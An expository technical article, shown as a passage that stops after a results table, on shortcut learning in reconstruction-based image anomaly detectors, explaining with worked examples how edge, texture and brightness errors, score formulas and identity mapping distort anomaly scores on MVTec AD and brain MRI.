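# Shortcut learning in reconstruction-based anomaly detectors: when reconstruction error follows irrelevant image features

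## How reconstruction-based detectors work and what a shortcut means for them

Visual anomaly detection is the task of finding images, or regions of images, that depart from the normal, such as a scratch on a screw or a lesion in a brain scan. In its most common form, the detector learns only from normal images, those without defects or lesions, and is first tested on anomalies after training. Bergmann, Batzner and colleagues (2021) give the industrial reasons for this in *The MVTec Anomaly Detection Dataset*. Factories tune their processes to produce few defective parts, so they have many pictures of good parts but few of bad ones, and often nobody knows beforehand which defects will turn up.

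A reconstruction-based detector learns to reproduce normal images and flags whatever it reproduces badly. But a bad reproduction can have many causes. The network may blur a glossy rim or get the background brightness slightly wrong, and these errors count towards the anomaly score just as an error on a scratch does.

### From image to score

The usual network is an autoencoder. Its encoder $e$ compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the latent code $z = e(x)$, and its decoder $d$ builds a reconstruction of the image, $\hat{x} = d(z)$, from that code. The code is far smaller than the image, so the network cannot store every pixel. The autoencoders that Bergmann and colleagues tested reduce an image of 256 × 256 pixels to 128 numbers; shorter codes gave degenerate reconstructions, and longer ones brought no significant improvement. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until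 the reconstruction error on normal images is small. In the simplest case, this error is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the image and its reconstruction.

At test time the detector encodes and decodes a new image, then subtracts the reconstruction from the original, pixel by pixel, to get the residual map. A formula reduces the map to one number, the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The formula varies between systems. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, use the squared distance $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$, which is the sum of the squared errors of all pixels. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024), in *Can I trust my anomaly detection system?*, use the largest difference in the map.

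This choice can change which of two images gets the higher anomaly score. Suppose a scratch covers 20 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image with values between 0 and 1, and the network copies everything perfectly except the scratch, where each pixel is off by 0.5. The squared errors add up to 5, and the largest difference is 0.5. If a normal image of the same size comes out 0.05 too dark everywhere, its squared errors add up to 25, and its largest difference is 0.05. The normal image therefore scores as more anomalous than the scratched one under the sum, but less anomalous under the maximum.

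The threshold is also hard to set because the training data contain no anomalies. Bergmann and colleagues prefer to estimate it from held-out normal images, for instance as the mean score of those images plus some number of standard deviations. Rashid and colleagues instead chose the threshold that best separated normal from anomalous images in the test set. Their accuracies of 90% on hazelnuts and 80% on screws are therefore best cases that a factory without labelled defects could not count on.

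Many of these detectors use a variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$, where an ordinary autoencoder outputs one code. Typically it produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each number in the code, and the network then draws $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ random Gaussian noise. The decoder likewise gives a distribution over images, $p(x|z)$. Training maximises

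$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, is high when the codes drawn for an image lead the decoder to give that image a high probability. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, this term is the negative squared error, up to constants. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. Subtracting this divergence regularises the code by keeping it close to the prior. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model. The tutorial *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between the bound and $\log p(x)$ equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution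 and the exact distribution of codes given the image.

A variational autoencoder can score an image by a probability as well as by the plain residual. It is less clear whether this helps detection. Bergmann and colleagues point out that neither an early application to brain scans nor their own earlier experiments showed a significant advantage over ordinary autoencoders. Rashid and colleagues use a hybrid system that adds a discriminator to a variational autoencoder. The discriminator is a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic output.

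### The reconstruction assumption

All these variants assume that the network reconstructs anomalies worse than normal content. Ideally, an intact hazelnut passes through the network nearly unchanged, while a cracked one comes out looking intact because the network has only learned codes for intact hazelnuts. Subtracting the reconstruction from the input then leaves only the crack in the residual map.

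Training improves the network's copies of normal images, but it doesn't penalise a good copy of a crack, because the training images contain no cracks. Whether the network copies a crack badly depends on its size and design and on how much the crack resembles things it can already reproduce. Even the copies of normal images are imperfect and leave residuals, particularly at borders, where Rashid and colleagues note that models of this kind produce blurred copies.

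### MVTec AD and the measures of success

Much of the industrial evidence comes from MVTec AD, a dataset that Bergmann and colleagues built at MVTec Software. It has 5,354 high-resolution photographs in 15 categories, ten of objects such as bottles, screws and hazelnuts, and five of textures such as carpet and wood. The 3,629 training images are all normal. The test set has 467 normal and 1,258 anomalous images, with 73 types of defect that the team made by hand to look realistic. Each anomalous image comes with a ground-truth mask, a human-drawn map of the defective pixels. If a part is missing, the mask covers where it should have been.

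Each MVTec AD category is a separate problem with its own normal images. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (May 2026) still called MVTec AD the standard benchmark for unsupervised industrial anomaly detection, although MVTec has released a successor, MVTec AD 2, with a public evaluation server.

Researchers usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies that a detector catches against the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold changes. The area is the probability that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two normal images score 0.2 and 0.5, and two anomalous ones score 0.4 and 0.9. The anomalous image scores higher in three of the four anomalous-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

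IoU (intersection over union) and Dice measure whether the detector marked the right place. Suppose that in the image with score 0.9, the ground-truth mask covers 10 pixels and the detector also marks 10 pixels, 5 of them inside the mask. IoU divides the overlap by all pixels that either one covers, $5/15 \approx 0.33$. Dice divides twice the overlap by the sum of the two areas, $10/20 = 0.5$. If the detector's 10 pixels were in the opposite corner of the image instead, IoU and Dice would both drop to 0, but the AUROC would still be 0.75 because it depends only on the four scores.

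That last AUROC is image-level. *Multi-AD* (2026), like many papers, also reports a pixel-level AUROC, which classifies every pixel separately and so depends on location. But it can still overstate a detector's performance. Bergmann and colleagues report that only 2.7% of the pixels in the MVTec AD test set are anomalous. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of the normal pixels therefore marks a larger area in error than all the defects in the set cover.

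### Shortcuts with and without labels

The idea of a shortcut comes from work on classifiers, networks that learn from labelled examples. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy demonstration, a network learns to tell stars from moons using images in which the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It classifies similar new images very well but guesses at random when the shapes appear elsewhere, because it has learned their positions. The paper also cites a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease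 is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts more formally. A task has a target and a set of relevant features. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Which features are relevant depends on the task. The water behind a duck is irrelevant to classifying birds by anatomy but relevant to classifying them by habitat. For an anomaly detector, the irrelevant features, called nuisance features, are those with no bearing on whether the image is anomalous, such as the background or the overall brightness.

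Shortcut learning is also called the Clever Hans effect, in which a correct decision is reached from the wrong features. Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a January 2026 review, recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to small, unintended changes in its handler's expression and posture.

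Shortcuts can also arise in a detector trained without labels, though less obviously than in a classifier. Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts partly to discriminative learning, in which a network may pick any feature that happens to separate the classes and ignore everything else about the object. An autoencoder has no labels for a nuisance feature to correlate with, and it must reproduce the entire image. But the detector then reduces the residual map to a single number, and a nuisance feature can dominate that number.

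In a reconstruction-based detector, a shortcut is a nuisance feature that the score depends on and that happens to give good results on the test data. It has three possible sources: the kinds of normal content that the network reconstructs badly, the weight the score formula gives those errors, and the make-up of the test set. As an example of the third, suppose a photographer took all the pictures of defective parts on an afternoon when the lamp was a little brighter. Any detector whose error grows with brightness would get a high AUROC on those pictures, though no training image linked brightness with defects. The term "shortcut learning" fits a little loosely here, because the network learned to copy images, and the shortcut arises when someone uses its errors as a score.

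Kauffmann and colleagues trained three types of detector on the same images and found that each failed in a different way. They concluded that the effect comes more from the structure of the models than from the data. The comparison supports a large role for structure, but it can't rule out a contribution from the test set, which was also the same for all three.

### Three outcomes, and how identity mapping differs

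Nuisance features can affect a detector's decision in three ways, and only two of them lower its measured accuracy.

The simplest failure is a false alarm, such as when a flawless screw gets a high score because the network reconstructs its thread poorly. Rashid and colleagues' detector flagged 10 of 41 normal screws and 3 of 40 normal hazelnuts. A normal image contains no anomaly, so its whole score comes from normal content, which means nuisance error caused all 13 false alarms.

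A detector can also raise a correct alarm for the wrong reason, as when a screw is damaged but the score comes from an intact part of the image. Rashid and colleagues show four correctly flagged screws in which the regions that contributed most to the reconstruction error contain no damage. This is the Clever Hans effect in the strict sense, and it raises the AUROC.

Nuisance error can also hide an anomaly. If normal screws routinely score up to 0.6, the threshold must be near 0.6, and the detector will miss a scratch that leaves a residual of 0.4. In Rashid and colleagues' study, one hazelnut has a small surface crack that stands out in their analysis of the reconstruction error, but its score falls below the threshold, so the detector passes it as good. The detector missed 8 of 70 anomalous hazelnuts and 22 of 119 anomalous screws.

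A detector can also miss an anomaly because the network copied it. A network that reproduces any input, including anomalies, has learned an identity mapping, and its residual at the defect is small no matter how clean the rest of the residual map is. Some papers call this the "identity shortcut", which is confusing because a shortcut is an irrelevant feature that the score responds to, while identity mapping is a failure of the score to respond to anomalies. Users can discover identity mapping when it is the only problem, because the detector gives low scores to everything and does badly on a benchmark, whereas a detector with a shortcut may do well.

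Both can occur in one image. Kauffmann and colleagues describe a bottle, photographed from above, with a large contamination at its centre. Their autoencoder reproduced the contamination more accurately than some normal patterns near the bottle's edge. The contamination therefore added little to the anomaly score and the normal edge added a lot, but the detector still correctly classified the bottle as anomalous. Its AUROC across all test bottles was 0.95.

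## Imperfect reconstruction: how edges, texture and background enter the score

In the contaminated bottle that Kauffmann and colleagues describe, an intact edge added a lot to the anomaly score and the contamination added little. This can happen because the residual at a pixel combines the change caused by the anomaly with the network's error in copying the image, and subtracting the reconstruction from the image does not separate them.

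### Anomaly signal and reconstruction error

Let $\tilde{x}$ be the image as it would look without its anomaly. The actual image at pixel $i$ is then $x_i = \tilde{x}_i + \delta_i$, where $\delta_i$ is the anomaly signal, the amount by which the anomaly changes the intensity. Outside the anomaly, $\delta_i$ is zero. Suppose for the moment that the network removes the anomaly completely and makes only the mistakes it would make on a normal image. Its reconstruction is $\hat{x}_i = \tilde{x}_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is the reconstruction error, and the residual is

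$$|x_i - \hat{x}_i| = |\delta_i - e_i|.$$

For a normal pixel $j$ this is just $|e_j|$, so the normal pixel outranks the anomalous one whenever

$$|e_j| > |\delta_i - e_i|.$$

*On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* (Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues, 2022) gives this condition with a different sign convention for the error. If the condition holds for one normal pixel against every pixel of the anomaly, any threshold that flags part of the anomaly also flags that normal pixel.

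The condition also gives a strength above which an anomaly is certain to stand out. If no error in the image exceeds $E$, the residual on the anomaly is at least $|\delta_i| - E$, and the residual everywhere else is at most $E$. The anomaly therefore outranks every normal pixel if $|\delta_i| > 2E$. With intensities from 0 to 1 and $E = 0.1$, a lesion 0.25 brighter than the tissue it replaces will do so, while one 0.15 brighter may not. Since $E$ is the worst error in the image, a single badly copied edge can raise it enough to remove the guarantee.

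### Why the error collects at edges and in texture

A short latent code can't record where every thread of a carpet lies. *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations* (2020) therefore assumes that the code can't hold the phase of fine patterns, meaning the exact position of their light and dark bands. For a single wave of amplitude $A$, the squared error averages $A^2/2$ per pixel if the decoder leaves the wave out, and $A^2$ if it draws the wave at full strength but in a random position. Training on squared error therefore favours leaving the texture out, which blurs the reconstruction.

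Bredell, Flouris and colleagues (2023), in *Explicitly Minimizing the Blur Error of Variational Autoencoders*, explain why training does so little to correct the blur. They treat the reconstruction as the original image convolved with a blur kernel $k$. With $\mathcal{F}$ for the Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns, the size of the error at each frequency is

$$|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,|1 - \mathcal{F}(k)|.$$

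The second factor grows with frequency because blur mostly removes fine detail. But the power of natural images, $|\mathcal{F}(x)|^2$, falls roughly as the inverse square of frequency, so coarse structure still dominates the total. A network can therefore lower its training loss far more by getting broad shapes right than by sharpening edges.

An error that is small in total can still be large in a few places. If an edge where the intensity jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 is blurred with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one pixel, the residual is about 0.18 at the two pixels that meet at the edge, 0.04 one pixel further out and below 0.01 beyond that. The same blur changes nothing in a flat area. It turns one-pixel-wide stripes that alternate between 0.4 and 0.6 into an almost even grey, which leaves a residual of about 0.1 at every pixel of the pattern.

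Sharper output doesn't necessarily help. If the network draws the edge sharp but one pixel too far to the left, the residual along it is 0.6. Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018) demonstrate the problem in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity To Autoencoders* with a checkerboard of 128 × 128 pixels on which they drew grey strokes and dots as defects. An autoencoder trained only on intact checkerboards removed the defects from its reconstruction, as intended. But it also slightly misplaced the edges of the squares, and the squared residuals there were as large as those on the defects.

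They found a similar weakness in greyscale photographs of a nanofibrous material. The autoencoder again changed the defective regions, but the residual map hardly revealed them, and the pixel-level AUROC was only 0.688. The same architecture reached 0.966 when they replaced squared error with structural similarity, which compares small patches by brightness, contrast and structure. They changed the training loss and the residual map together, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

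Normal anatomy in medical images also has edges and texture. *FDP* (2025), a study of filtering for brain scans, finds that lesions are mostly smooth, broad shapes. They fade as a filter removes more of the coarse content, while anatomical boundaries largely survive up to a certain level of filtering. A network that loses fine detail will therefore tend to leave these boundaries in the residual map. *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection* notes that vessels, bronchi and normal variations in texture can resemble lesions in lung scans.

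### What the score formula does with the error

Take an image of 128 × 128 pixels, 16,384 in all. A defect covers 100 of them and leaves a residual of 0.30 at each, and the network's ordinary error leaves 0.05 at every other pixel. The summed squared error is

$$100 \times 0.30^2 + 16{,}284 \times 0.05^2 = 9.0 + 40.7 = 49.7.$$

A normal image with a residual of 0.05 everywhere scores $16{,}384 \times 0.05^2 = 41.0$. The residual on the defect is six times the ordinary error, but the defect supplies only 18% of the defective image's score of 49.7. A normal image scores higher than the defective one once its own residual is just over 0.055 everywhere, because $\sqrt{49.7/16{,}384} \approx 0.0551$. So a rise of about a tenth in the ordinary error, perhaps from a rougher batch of material, raises the score more than the defect does. If the detector sums absolute errors instead of squared ones,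 a rise of about 3% has the same effect. Using the mean instead of the sum doesn't change the ranking of images of the same size.

More generally, a defect that covers a share $f$ of the image and has $r$ times the squared error of the background multiplies the score by $1 + f(r-1)$. In the example, $f = 0.0061$ and $r = 36$, so the score rises by 21%. The rise is much smaller for small lesions in whole brain volumes. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026), a review of a neighbouring field in which networks produce scans from raw scanner data, applies the same calculation to a lesion of about 100 cubic millimetres. Even if the squared error in the lesion is a hundred times that of the background, the error of the whole volume rises by less than 1%. This figure comes from a calculation that assumes an even background error, not from measurements on patients.

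The maximum avoids this dilution, but a single pixel can determine it. The defective image scores 0.30, lower than a normal image with one badly rebuilt edge pixel at 0.31. If every image of a product has an edge that leaves a residual of 0.35, the maximum is 0.35 with or without the defect, so the score cannot be used to detect it.

Some newer detectors use formulas between these extremes. *StructCore* (2026), a scoring method for detectors that compare image features, averages the highest 1% of the values in the map as one of its measures, since the maximum keeps only a single extreme response. *Panda* (2026), a detector for pelvic scans, uses the share of pixels above a reference level, which comes from healthy training images. These rules tolerate a stray pixel, but a long edge can still defeat them, as the same 128 × 128 image shows:

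| Score formula | Defective image | Normal image, 0.05 everywhere | Normal image that scores higher than the defective one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared errors | 49.7 | 41.0 | Residual just over 0.055 at every pixel |
| Maximum | 0.30 | 0.05 | One pixel at 0.31 |
| Mean of the highest 1% | 0.20 | 0.05 | An outline of 163 pixels at 0.21 |
| Share of pixels above 0.10 | 0.61% | 0% | 101 pixels at 0.11 |

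The outline of a round part 60 pixels across is about 190 pixels long, so the third case needs nothing unusual.

The older formulas remain in use. *Rethinking Structural Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes summation as the typical way to get an image score, and *Group Equivariant Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Computational Cytology* (2026) scores images of single cells by the mean squared residual over all pixels and colour channels. *ARES* (2022) explains that such sums assume Gaussian errors with the same variance at every pixel. Under that assumption, an error of 0.1 is equally surprising on a sharp edge, where such errors are routine, and on a plain background, where they almost never occur. One proposed remedy is to rescale the residual by the usual error at each location.

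The example also shows that a large ordinary error need not hurt image-level detection. If every image had an ordinary error of exactly 0.05, the sum would separate the two groups perfectly, 49.7 against 41.0. The problem arises when the error varies between images because of a busier background, a different pose or a change in the light. Variation unrelated to the defects blurs the ranking and lowers the AUROC, but if the defective test images happen to be the busier ones, the variation raises the AUROC and the detector has a shortcut. Locating a defect within an image is harmed instead by differences in error between that image's pixels, so error at the edges can be enough to harm it even when that error is the same in every image.

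### The blind spot in brain scans

Meissen and colleagues tested how much these errors matter for finding anomalies within an image. They used 800 T2-weighted MRI brain scans of healthy young adults, with intensities scaled from 0 to 1. They trained on 60% of the scans and tested on the central slice of each remaining scan. In each test slice, they changed the pixels in a circle of radius 20 at a random place in the brain. This gave them the same image with and without the anomaly, which scans of real patients can't provide.

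They measured average precision, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous) against recall (the share of anomalous pixels that are flagged). A perfect map scores 1, and a random map would score around 0.02 because the circle covers about 1,260 of the 65,536 pixels.

In the first experiment, they filled the circle with a single intensity, which they varied from 0 to 1. They used no network to produce the reconstruction, only the healthy slice after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation between 0 and 5 pixels. This imaginary detector therefore always removed the anomaly completely, and its only fault was blur. Even with slight blur, average precision fell sharply for circles with intensities between about 0.2 and 0.6, although very bright circles remained easy to find.

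The decomposition explains this. The average intensity of the brain in these scans is 0.446, so a circle of about that intensity differs little from the tissue it replaces, and its signal $\delta_i$ is smaller than the blur error at the brain's many edges. Few normal pixels are brighter than 0.6, so a bright circle produces a large signal almost anywhere. Meissen and colleagues checked this explanation by stretching the contrast of each slice until its intensities were spread evenly over the whole range. Precision then fell across the whole range too, which is good evidence that the blind spot depends on the intensities of the normal tissue.

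The second experiment changed the texture but kept the overall intensity about the same. One version randomly shuffled the pixels within the circle, which destroys all anatomy there and would be obvious to any human viewer. The shuffled circle was about as hard to detect as a flat circle of intensity 0.44, close to the brain average. Two milder changes, which pushed the tissue towards or away from the circle's centre, were even harder to detect.

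This happens because the residual compares each pixel only with its own reconstruction, not with its neighbours. If the original pixels in the circle have variance $v$, shuffling them gives an average squared signal of about $2v$, and filling the circle with their mean gives $v$. Both values are small wherever the tissue is fairly uniform, no matter how strange the result looks.

The third experiment replaced the blur with trained networks: ordinary autoencoders with latent codes of several sizes, spatial autoencoders (whose code keeps the layout of a small image), and a VQ-VAE (which builds its code from a learned list of entries). The VQ-VAE's code is far larger than the others', with about five times as many numbers as the slice has pixels. All the networks minimised absolute rather than squared error, but both favour leaving out detail whose position the code can't hold.

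At first, each network reconstructed the healthy slice, and the team compared the result with the altered slice, so the anomaly could not leak into the reconstruction, as in the blur experiment. Precision again dropped at intensities around 0.4. The VQ-VAE behaved like a blur of 0.61 pixels and the ordinary autoencoders like a blur of 5 pixels, the strongest tested in the blur experiment. Larger codes gave better reconstructions and slightly better detection.

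When the networks reconstructed the altered slice itself, as they would in practice, the ranking of the ordinary autoencoders reversed, and those with larger codes did worse than those with smaller ones. The VQ-VAE's performance fell the most, particularly on darker circles. The better networks lost accuracy because they copied the anomaly too. Improving the reconstruction therefore reduces error in normal parts of the image but can also hide the anomaly, depending on what the network can copy.

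The experiments can't show how often a detector would miss real disease, because they used flat or scrambled circles of a single size instead of lesions. Meissen and colleagues note that they did not cover anomalies such as an organ of abnormal size. Average precision within each slice also measures only localisation, so a detector with this blind spot could still rank whole images well. The scans were greyscale, and a red stain on green cloth of the same brightness disappears in greyscale but leaves a strong signal in the colour channels. Meissen and colleagues suspected that the problem is less severe in colour images because these methods had done well in industrial inspection.

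### Real lesions, colour images and diffusion models

Later work on brain scans supports the role of contrast. In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) trained six detectors on two types of healthy scan, with nearly 3,000 of each, and tested them on tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis and other lesions. Most of the detectors missed small and low-contrast lesions more often and did better on bright ones, which is consistent with the blind spot. But size and contrast vary together in real disease, and small lesions are also harder to detect for other reasons. Reconstruction-based methods still gave the best segmentations, particularly those inspired by diffusion models.

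A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images step by step. A typical detector adds some noise to the test image, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026), in *MIRTO*, note that such models made reconstructions more faithful but tend either to copy the anomaly or to generate healthy tissue that differs from the patient's own. Like blur, this generated tissue leaves a residual where nothing is wrong.

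*Unsupervised Brain Anomaly Detection as a Bayesian Inverse Problem with Diffusion Prior* (2026) reports that three diffusion detectors performed worse than simpler denoising networks and methods that train on artificial anomalies. The paper's own diffusion model estimates a mask of the anomaly directly, without taking a residual, and detects anomalies better than standard diffusion models. But the simpler methods that outperformed the three detectors also used residuals, so the residual can't be the whole reason those detectors did worse.

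In colour industrial images, the errors at edges and in texture persist. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RcAE*, say that losing fine detail causes false positives in normal areas. Their autoencoder processes the image several times to remove defects more thoroughly, but each pass loses more normal detail, so they added a second network to restore it. *Normality-Preserving Continual Industrial Anomaly Detection via Orthogonal LoRA Banks* (2026) shows another detector, CDAD, producing residual-like responses in normal regions with complex texture or strong edges. These are selected pictures in a paper that presents a competing method, and they don't show how often such responses occur.

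In *SurvAD*, Zhang (2026) extends the decomposition to networks that copy part of the anomaly. If a share $S_d$ of an anomaly of strength $|d|$ survives the reconstruction, the residual there is about $|d|(1 - S_d)$. A normal detail of strength $|u|$ likewise leaves about $|u|(1 - S_u)$. Zhang measured these shares on MVTec AD using DeCo-Diff, a diffusion detector that corrects a compressed version of the image in five steps. After a single step, the median surviving share was 0.34 for artificial anomalies and 0.84 for normal detail. The anomaly therefore left 66% of its strength in the residual and the normal detail 16%, so a normal detail about four times as strong as the anomaly would look just as anomalous.

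How much losing detail harms detection depends on the product. Zhang ran DeCo-Diff with one step instead of five, which keeps less of both anomalies and normal detail. Pixel-level average precision fell by about 22 percentage points on carpet and on leather, but rose by 3 points on grid, where defects surviving reconstruction were the bigger problem.

Texture errors also harm detection indirectly. A detector must average its residual map over neighbouring pixels to suppress them, which spreads the response to a real defect onto the normal pixels around it. DeCo-Diff flagged 48% of the normal pixels within 8 pixels of a defect at a threshold that flagged 1% of all other normal pixels. Excluding the normal pixels near defects from the ranking raised its average precision from 76.8% to 88.9%.

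At the image level, though, DeCo-Diff reached an AUROC of 99.2% on MVTec AD, using the maximum of its map as the score. This fits the suspicion that colour industrial images are easier, at least for deciding whether a part is defective. The comparison with the brain experiments is loose, because DeCo-Diff combines the pixel residual with a residual in its compressed code, and many defects in MVTec AD are easy to see.

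Reconstruction errors on the training images understate the errors on new normal images. Zhang found that the 99.9th percentile of DeCo-Diff's anomaly map averaged 8.4 on normal training images, 22.3 on unseen normal images and 24.4 on the normal test images. The network had memorised much of the fine detail in its training images, so a threshold based on them would be far too low for new parts from the same production line.

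## How what the network can copy decides what the score ignores

The anomaly score measures only the changes that the network can't reproduce, whether they come from a crack or a shadow. Training on normal images doesn't determine which other images the network can reproduce.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose an image has only two pixels and all normal images are evenly lit, such as (0.8, 0.8), (1, 1) and (1.3, 1.3). A linear autoencoder with a one-number code can copy them all perfectly. Its encoder computes the average, $z = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, and its decoder outputs $(z, z)$. The network has learned the direction (1, 1), which is overall brightness, and its squared error on any image is

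$$(x_1 - z)^2 + (x_2 - z)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

The image (10, 10) is more than seven times as bright as any of these normal images, but its error is zero. The image (1.2, 0.8) is much closer to them, but the network reconstructs it as (1, 1), so each pixel is off by 0.2 and the squared error is 0.08.

Whether the detector should ignore brightness depends on the task. If the factory's lamp varies from day to day, brightness is a nuisance feature, but if (10, 10) shows an overheated part that glows, the detector misses a serious fault. The error of 0.08 is also ambiguous, since it could come from a scratch on the right-hand pixel or from a lamp slightly too far to the left.

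### Perfect copies of images far from the training data

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that the same thing happens with any number of pixels. They start with principal component analysis, which keeps the $d$ directions along which the training images vary most. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $V_d$, the reconstruction of an image $x$, written as a row of numbers, is $xV_dV_d^{T}$. Now take any image $a = cV_d^{T}$ that is itself a combination of the kept directions. Because the directions are perpendicular and have length one, $V_d^{T}V_d$ is the identity matrix, so

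$$\hat{a} = cV_d^{T}V_dV_d^{T} = cV_d^{T} = a.$$

The error is zero however large $c$ is, so an image can be arbitrarily far from every training image along the kept directions and still have no error. A linear autoencoder trained to its optimum keeps the same directions, so the proof also applies to it.

For nonlinear networks, Bouman and Heskes have a proof only for a simple dataset, the two-pixel diagonal above. They use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If every unit is switched on for all the training data, the network is linear there and keeps copying $(c, c)$ for any larger $c$. They expect similar behaviour in bigger networks, because no more units switch on or off beyond the edge of the data.

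Their experiments with two-dimensional data fit this. A small ReLU network trained on one cluster of 100 points almost perfectly reconstructed points in a region well outside the cluster. With sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, the low-error region stayed close to the cluster. But when there were two clusters, the sigmoid network also had low error in a strip between them, where there were no training points.

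They then trained a convolutional autoencoder with a two-number code on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s from the MNIST dataset. Because the code was so small, they could scan the plane of possible codes, decode each point into an image and pass that image through the network again. One such image resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for a normal digit was 8.47. A second network, trained on 0s and 1s, reconstructed a blend of the two digits with an error of 0.022, while its lowest error for a normal digit was 1.61.

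These images show that the failure is possible, but they give little evidence of how often a real defect would escape. The search favours easy images because it draws them from the decoder, so the network can already output them. The problem also didn't appear with every choice of digits or every random starting point, and some low-error regions vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One region contained slanted 1s, which are normal digits. Still, someone who has only normal images can't tell whether a particular network will fail on future anomalies.

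Particle physicists, who use autoencoders to look for unusual collisions, call this problem outlier reconstruction. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the ideal as a reconstruction error that rises as examples become less probable under the training data. The ordinary training loss has no term that would produce this relationship.

### Identity mapping and what remains in the score

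In the extreme case the network outputs $x$ for every input $x$. This identity mapping has zero training error and detects nothing.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) tested a plain autoencoder for clean, high-quality photographs. The autoencoder reproduced clean photographs with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 63.0 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error below 0.1% of the intensity range. It copied strongly blurred photographs almost as well, at 62.7 decibels. Its AUROC averaged 0.504 over 16 tests with noise, blur, rain and underwater scenes, where 0.5 is chance level.

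The AUROC varied widely around that average. It was 1.000 for noise but 0.295 for underwater photographs, which means that the underwater photographs usually had smaller errors than the clean ones and were ranked as less anomalous. The network copied both kinds of photograph well, and the underwater ones may have had smaller errors because they contain less fine detail.

The earlier example of a 128 × 128 image shows how this happens. There, a defect of 100 pixels left a residual of 0.30, the ordinary error was 0.05, and the defect supplied 18% of the summed squared error. If the network copies 80% of the defect, the defect's residual falls to 0.06 and the sum becomes

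$$100 \times 0.06^2 + 16{,}284 \times 0.05^2 = 0.36 + 40.71 = 41.07.$$

The defect now makes up less than 1% of the score, and a normal image outranks the defective one if its ordinary error is 0.2% higher. Almost all of the score is nuisance error, which can still produce a high AUROC through a shortcut, so partial copying can be harder to notice than a complete identity mapping.

### Whether a small code prevents copying

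An obvious defence is to make the latent code too small to hold the anomaly. Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, argue that this works and that earlier papers were wrong to blame identity mapping for the failures of autoencoders. They consider a network in which one linear layer compresses $D$ features into a code of $d$ numbers and another expands the code back to $D$ features. The network is an identity mapping only if the product of the two layers' matrices is the $D \times D$ identity matrix. This gives $D^2$ equations with $2Dd$ unknowns, and they conclude that there is no solution if $d < D/2$.

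Counting equations leads to the right conclusion but isn't rigorous, and a standard argument gives a stronger conclusion. A product of matrices that passes through $d$ numbers has rank at most $d$, while the identity matrix has rank $D$, so any $d < D$ rules out an identity mapping. *ShortcutBreaker* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument to nonlinear layers by applying it to their derivatives.

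But a network that can't copy every image may still copy a particular anomaly. The two-pixel autoencoder can't be an identity mapping because its code is a single number, yet it copies (10, 10) perfectly. Bouman and Heskes chose a two-number code for their digits to rule out identity mapping, and they still found anomalies that the network reconstructed with almost no error. Cai and colleagues themselves observe that networks with small codes reconstruct some abnormal regions.

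Their second argument is that an ideal code would carry all the information needed to rebuild normal images and none about lesions. Training enforces only the first condition, so they recommend shrinking the code until it holds only about as much information as the normal images contain. They tested codes of 1 to 128 numbers on two sets of chest X-rays and two of brain MRI slices, all reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives the image-level AUROC.

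| Dataset | 128 numbers | Best size | 1 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA (chest X-ray) | 0.605 | 0.729, with 4 numbers | 0.665 |
| VinDr-CXR (chest X-ray) | 0.486 | 0.613, with 4 numbers | 0.594 |
| Brain Tumor (MRI) | 0.865 | 0.871, with 32 numbers | 0.366 |
| BraTS2021 (MRI) | 0.805 | 0.826, with 16 numbers | 0.728 |

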